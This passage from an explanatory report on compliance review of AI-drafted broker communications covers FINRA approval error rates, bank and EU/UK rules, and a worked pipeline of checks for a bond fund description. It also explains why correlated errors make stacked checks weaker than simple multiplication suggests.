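The notice also contains some of the best evidence on how well human approval works. Between 2023 and 2025, brokers filed 172,898 retail communications that FINRA's rules required them to submit after first use, and FINRA found 10% of them noncompliant. A qualified principal must approve each communication before the firm files it, so principals had approved roughly 17,000 communications that FINRA later faulted, and investors could already have seen them. Among filings by firms in their first year of membership, 69% were noncompliant. These figures show that a principal's approval is an output check with its own error rate, but they don't show how many errors principals caught before filing, and some of the faults were only technical.

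Arroyave, a practitioner who commented on the proposal, supports the risk-based approach but thinks FINRA pays too little attention to the earlier step of capturing messages, because a firm can't review a message it never captured. Similarly, a firm can't sample chatbot conversations that never reach its archive.

### Guidance for banks, and rules in Europe

Many large brokers belong to banking groups, which followed separate guidance on testing models, SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents that the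 agencies withdrew, including a 1997 document on credit scoring models.

The new guidance does not cover language models that write text. The Comptroller's bulletin, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, states that generative and agentic AI "are not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance does apply to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank might therefore have to apply it to a small classifier that scores claims, but not to the language model that wrote them. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI. A policy that cites SR 11-7 as the standard for a drafting model relies on a withdrawn document.

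In the EU, information that investment firms give clients must be fair, clear and not misleading, whether a person or a model wrote it. The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance as high-risk, but not systems that draft fund descriptions. It also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. The UK has the same "fair, clear and not misleading" standard, and its Consumer Duty requires firms to test, where appropriate, whether retail customers understand their messages. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk, which apply to certain banks, did not have the American exclusion for generative AI. Neither the EU nor the UK uses FINRA's threshold of 25 recipients. CRA describes international approaches to these risks as increasingly divergent.

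### One fund description from request to release

The website text about the Alder fund would reach more than 25 retail investors and promote a product, so a principal has to approve it first. FINRA doesn't prescribe the rest of the process, but a broker could organise it like this:

| Step | Owner | Output | If it fails or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | Product team | Current prospectus and performance data, with dates | No draft until the team supplies current documents |
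| Draft | Marketing | Text, prompt and model version | One retry, then an employee writes the text |
| Exact checks | Data team | Each figure marked as matched, wrong or not found | Wrong figures go to revision, the rest to a person |
| Rule check | Compliance | A finding and the rules behind it | Violations go to revision, anything unclear to a person |
| Source check | Compliance | Each claim beside the passage that supports it | Unsupported claims go to revision, unchecked ones to a person |
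| Sorting by risk | Compliance | A place in the queue and a deadline | Treat the draft as high-risk |
| Revision | Marketing | A new version, which goes through every check again | After two rounds, an employee rewrites the text |
| Human approval | Registered principal | Approval or refusal, with name and date | The text stays offline and a second principal takes over |
| Log | Records team | A permanent record of the steps above | No publication until the record exists |
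| Later sampling | Compliance testers who did not approve the text | Error counts by type | After an error, withdraw the text and look for similar ones; if a review is late, escalate it |
| Rule updates | Legal and compliance | New rules, test cases and an effective date | People review all affected messages |

In every row, an unfinished check doesn't count as an approval, even when a campaign's launch date makes it tempting to treat it as one. Otherwise, an overloaded server would have the same effect as an approval.

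The exact check finds the 6.2% in the performance data and the 0.45% in the prospectus, which gives it as the cost after the waiver. The draft passes if the program compares only the digits, but the program can flag the missing words "after the waiver" if it also compares what each figure measures, as in the checks on company results.

The rule check is well suited to required information:

```
if showsPerformance then showsStandardReturns
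if showsPerformance and hasSalesCharge then showsMaximumCharge
if showsPerformance then showsCostBeforeWaiver
```

The Alder fund has no sales charge, so the draft breaks only the first and third rules. A fourth rule, which bans projections, catches the projected 5%. But no formula can decide whether a description is balanced. The source check finds a passage in the prospectus about losses when interest rates rise, and that passage doesn't support the claim of "low risk". But the check could easily miss an imbalance such as three sentences on the fund's returns followed by half a sentence on its risks.

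The software then sorts the draft. Using FINRA's proposed factors, it would treat this one as high-risk because it promotes a product with performance data on a public website. The revised version reads:

"The Alder Bond Fund returned 6.2% in the year to September 30, 2026, and averaged 1.8% a year over five years and 2.4% over ten. It can lose value when interest rates rise or borrowers default. It costs 0.70% a year. A fee waiver, which the fund company has agreed to by contract, lowers this to 0.45% until April 30, 2027."

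The page states whether the waiver is voluntary or contractual and how long it lasts, because FINRA requires brokers that show the reduced cost to disclose both. The firm's template adds the standard warnings about past performance. The principal reads the finished page, including the layout, with the sources beside each claim. Before publication, a program confirms that the page still matches the approved text.

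The broker has to log a copy of the page, the dates of its first and last use, the principal's name and the approval date. If the page includes a chart or table, the broker must also record where the data came from. The storage system must either prevent anyone from altering or erasing the records or keep an audit trail of changes. The prompt, the model version and the result of each check are worth storing in the same place. Because the page promotes a specific fund, the broker must also file it with FINRA within ten business days of first use. The broker should put the waiver's end date in a calendar, since the page's last sentence may become false on May 1, 2027 without anyone editing it.

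### When the rule on projections changed

In October 2026, the SEC approved a new exception to FINRA's ban on projections. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) describes three conditions that brokers will have to meet to show projected returns. They must have written policies to ensure that the projection is relevant to its audience's likely finances and goals, explain its assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of its source. FINRA expects brokers to send projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, which usually excludes the general public.

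The Alder draft would therefore still fail on the website, but a similar sentence could pass in a document for pension funds. The rule check needs new variables for this:

```
before:  not projection
after:   if projection then suitableAudience
                        and assumptionsExplained
                        and sourceRecorded
```

Both versions also need the older exceptions, such as price targets in research reports. Someone has to decide which audiences are suitable, because a solver can only take that decision as input. Compliance can then test the change on pairs of messages that differ in one respect, such as the same projection sent to a pension fund and to the public.

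Brokers also need to update their approved sources. In a December 2021 answer, FINRA wrote that retail communications about private placements could not include target returns, even if they disclosed the assumptions and risks. If a broker keeps this answer among its sources without a note on the amendment, a source check will keep testing drafts against the old rule.

Rule 3110 requires firms to amend their written procedures promptly when rules change, but firms shouldn't apply a change before it takes effect. SEC staff approved an earlier version of the exception in July 2024, and the commission suspended that approval days later. A broker that updated its check on the day of the announcement would have approved messages that were still illegal. Each version of a rule should therefore have a start date, and the log should record which version the check used.

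Brokers that are also investment advisers can reuse some of their advisory work, because the new conditions closely follow the SEC's marketing rule for advisers. But Almazora reports that disclosures satisfying the SEC's rule do not automatically satisfy FINRA's, so a rule check from the advisory side needs testing against FINRA's rule before the brokerage uses it.

### How much reading is left

Suppose a broker produces 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are correct, and a person needs five minutes to review each draft the checks don't approve. No published error rates seem to exist for checks on broker messages, so the table uses two sets of rates from Amazon's test on altered answers about policy documents. A broker's rates could be very different.

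| | Amazon's check | Three model judges, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| False approval rate | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Correct drafts released | 134.1 | 291.6 |
| Wrong drafts released | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| All drafts released | 136 | 297 |
| Share of released drafts that are wrong | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Drafts sent to people | 864 | 703 |
| Review time | 72 hours | 59 hours |

Reviewing every draft by hand would take 83 hours, and Amazon's check saves 11 of them. The model judges save another 13 hours but release between three and four more wrong messages. The broker saves less than four hours of review for each additional wrong message, and one customer complaint could easily take longer to resolve.

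Most of the remaining risk is in human review. Amazon's check sends reviewers about 98 of the 100 wrong drafts and releases about two by mistake. If reviewers miss one in five, they release about 20 more. The check also barely raises the share of wrong drafts that reviewers see, which is 11%, compared with 10% of all drafts.

If the drafts are retail communications that need a principal's approval, the broker can't release any of them automatically, so a check can only shorten the review or focus it. Suppose principals spend two minutes instead of five on each of the 136 drafts that Amazon's check approved. This saves just under 7 hours. If the check also shows which claims lack support, and this cuts one minute from each of the other 864 reviews, it saves more than 14 additional hours. A check with low recall may therefore be more useful for its explanations than for its approvals, provided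 that principals still look for errors it didn't flag.

The firm can release correspondence automatically, but it has to look for errors afterwards. If 2 of the 136 released messages are wrong, a random 10% sample of 14 messages has only about a 20% chance of including at least one of the two. Reviewing all 136 would take 11 hours, which is all the time the check saved. The firm could instead combine samples from several months. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 sampled messages without an error to show that fewer than 1% of the released messages are wrong, as long as the model, the checks and the type of message stay the same.

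In FINRA's data on required filings, brokers filed an average of 299 retail communications in three years, but the median was eight. A small broker that files so few communications probably gains more from a good checklist than from software that someone has to test and maintain.

### Why error rates don't multiply

With three checks in a row, it is tempting to multiply their false approval rates. If each approves 10% of wrong drafts, the result would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. For two checks, the correct formula is:

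P(both approve) = P(first approves) × P(second approves, given that the first did)

All the probabilities here are for wrong drafts. The last term can be much higher than 10%, because a draft that passes one check is often the kind that passes the next.

Suppose 5 of 100 wrong drafts contain an error that no check can detect. Among the other 95, each check approves 5, and these mistakes are independent. Each check then approves 10 of the 100, as before. Together they do much worse than multiplication suggests:

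| Number of checks | Wrong drafts approved, by multiplication | Actually approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 5.3 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.1 in 100 | 5.01 in 100 |

The second check removes nearly half of the false approvals, and the third removes hardly any. No matter how many similar checks the firm adds, 5% of wrong drafts are still approved.

In Amazon's test, a check that used one translation of each answer approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. Requiring three translations to agree lowered this to 1.8%. If the three translations had gone wrong independently, the check would have approved only about one in 9,000 wrong answers, so the actual rate was roughly 160 times higher. The translations shared the same question, answer and policy model, and a flaw in any of these could cause errors in all three.

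The broker's checks can all miss the same error because they share inputs. If one language model extracts the figures for the exact check and the facts for the rule check, and mislabels 0.45% as the cost before the waiver, the wrong cost passes both checks. If the prospectus is last year's, the old fee passes the exact check and the source check, and a principal who opens the same file also confirms it. If the fund's manager resigned yesterday, none of the approved sources mentions it, so none of the checks can find the omission.

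Using a different model for one check helps with the mislabelled cost but not with the old prospectus. To catch the old prospectus, the broker needs a second source, such as the fund's latest filing with the SEC, or a program that compares the prospectus date with that of the most recent one on file. The software's approval can also influence the principal, for the same reasons that made reviewers of AI suggestions less accurate. The broker could make the two judgments more independent by having principals read a random share of drafts before they see the software's results.

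The only reliable way to measure the error rate of the whole process is to send drafts with planted errors through every step, including the principal's review. The planted errors should include outdated sources and missing facts as well as wrong numbers. Recording which checks approved each draft also shows where the checks overlap. If the source check never stops a draft that the exact check let through, it adds no protection against the planted errors.
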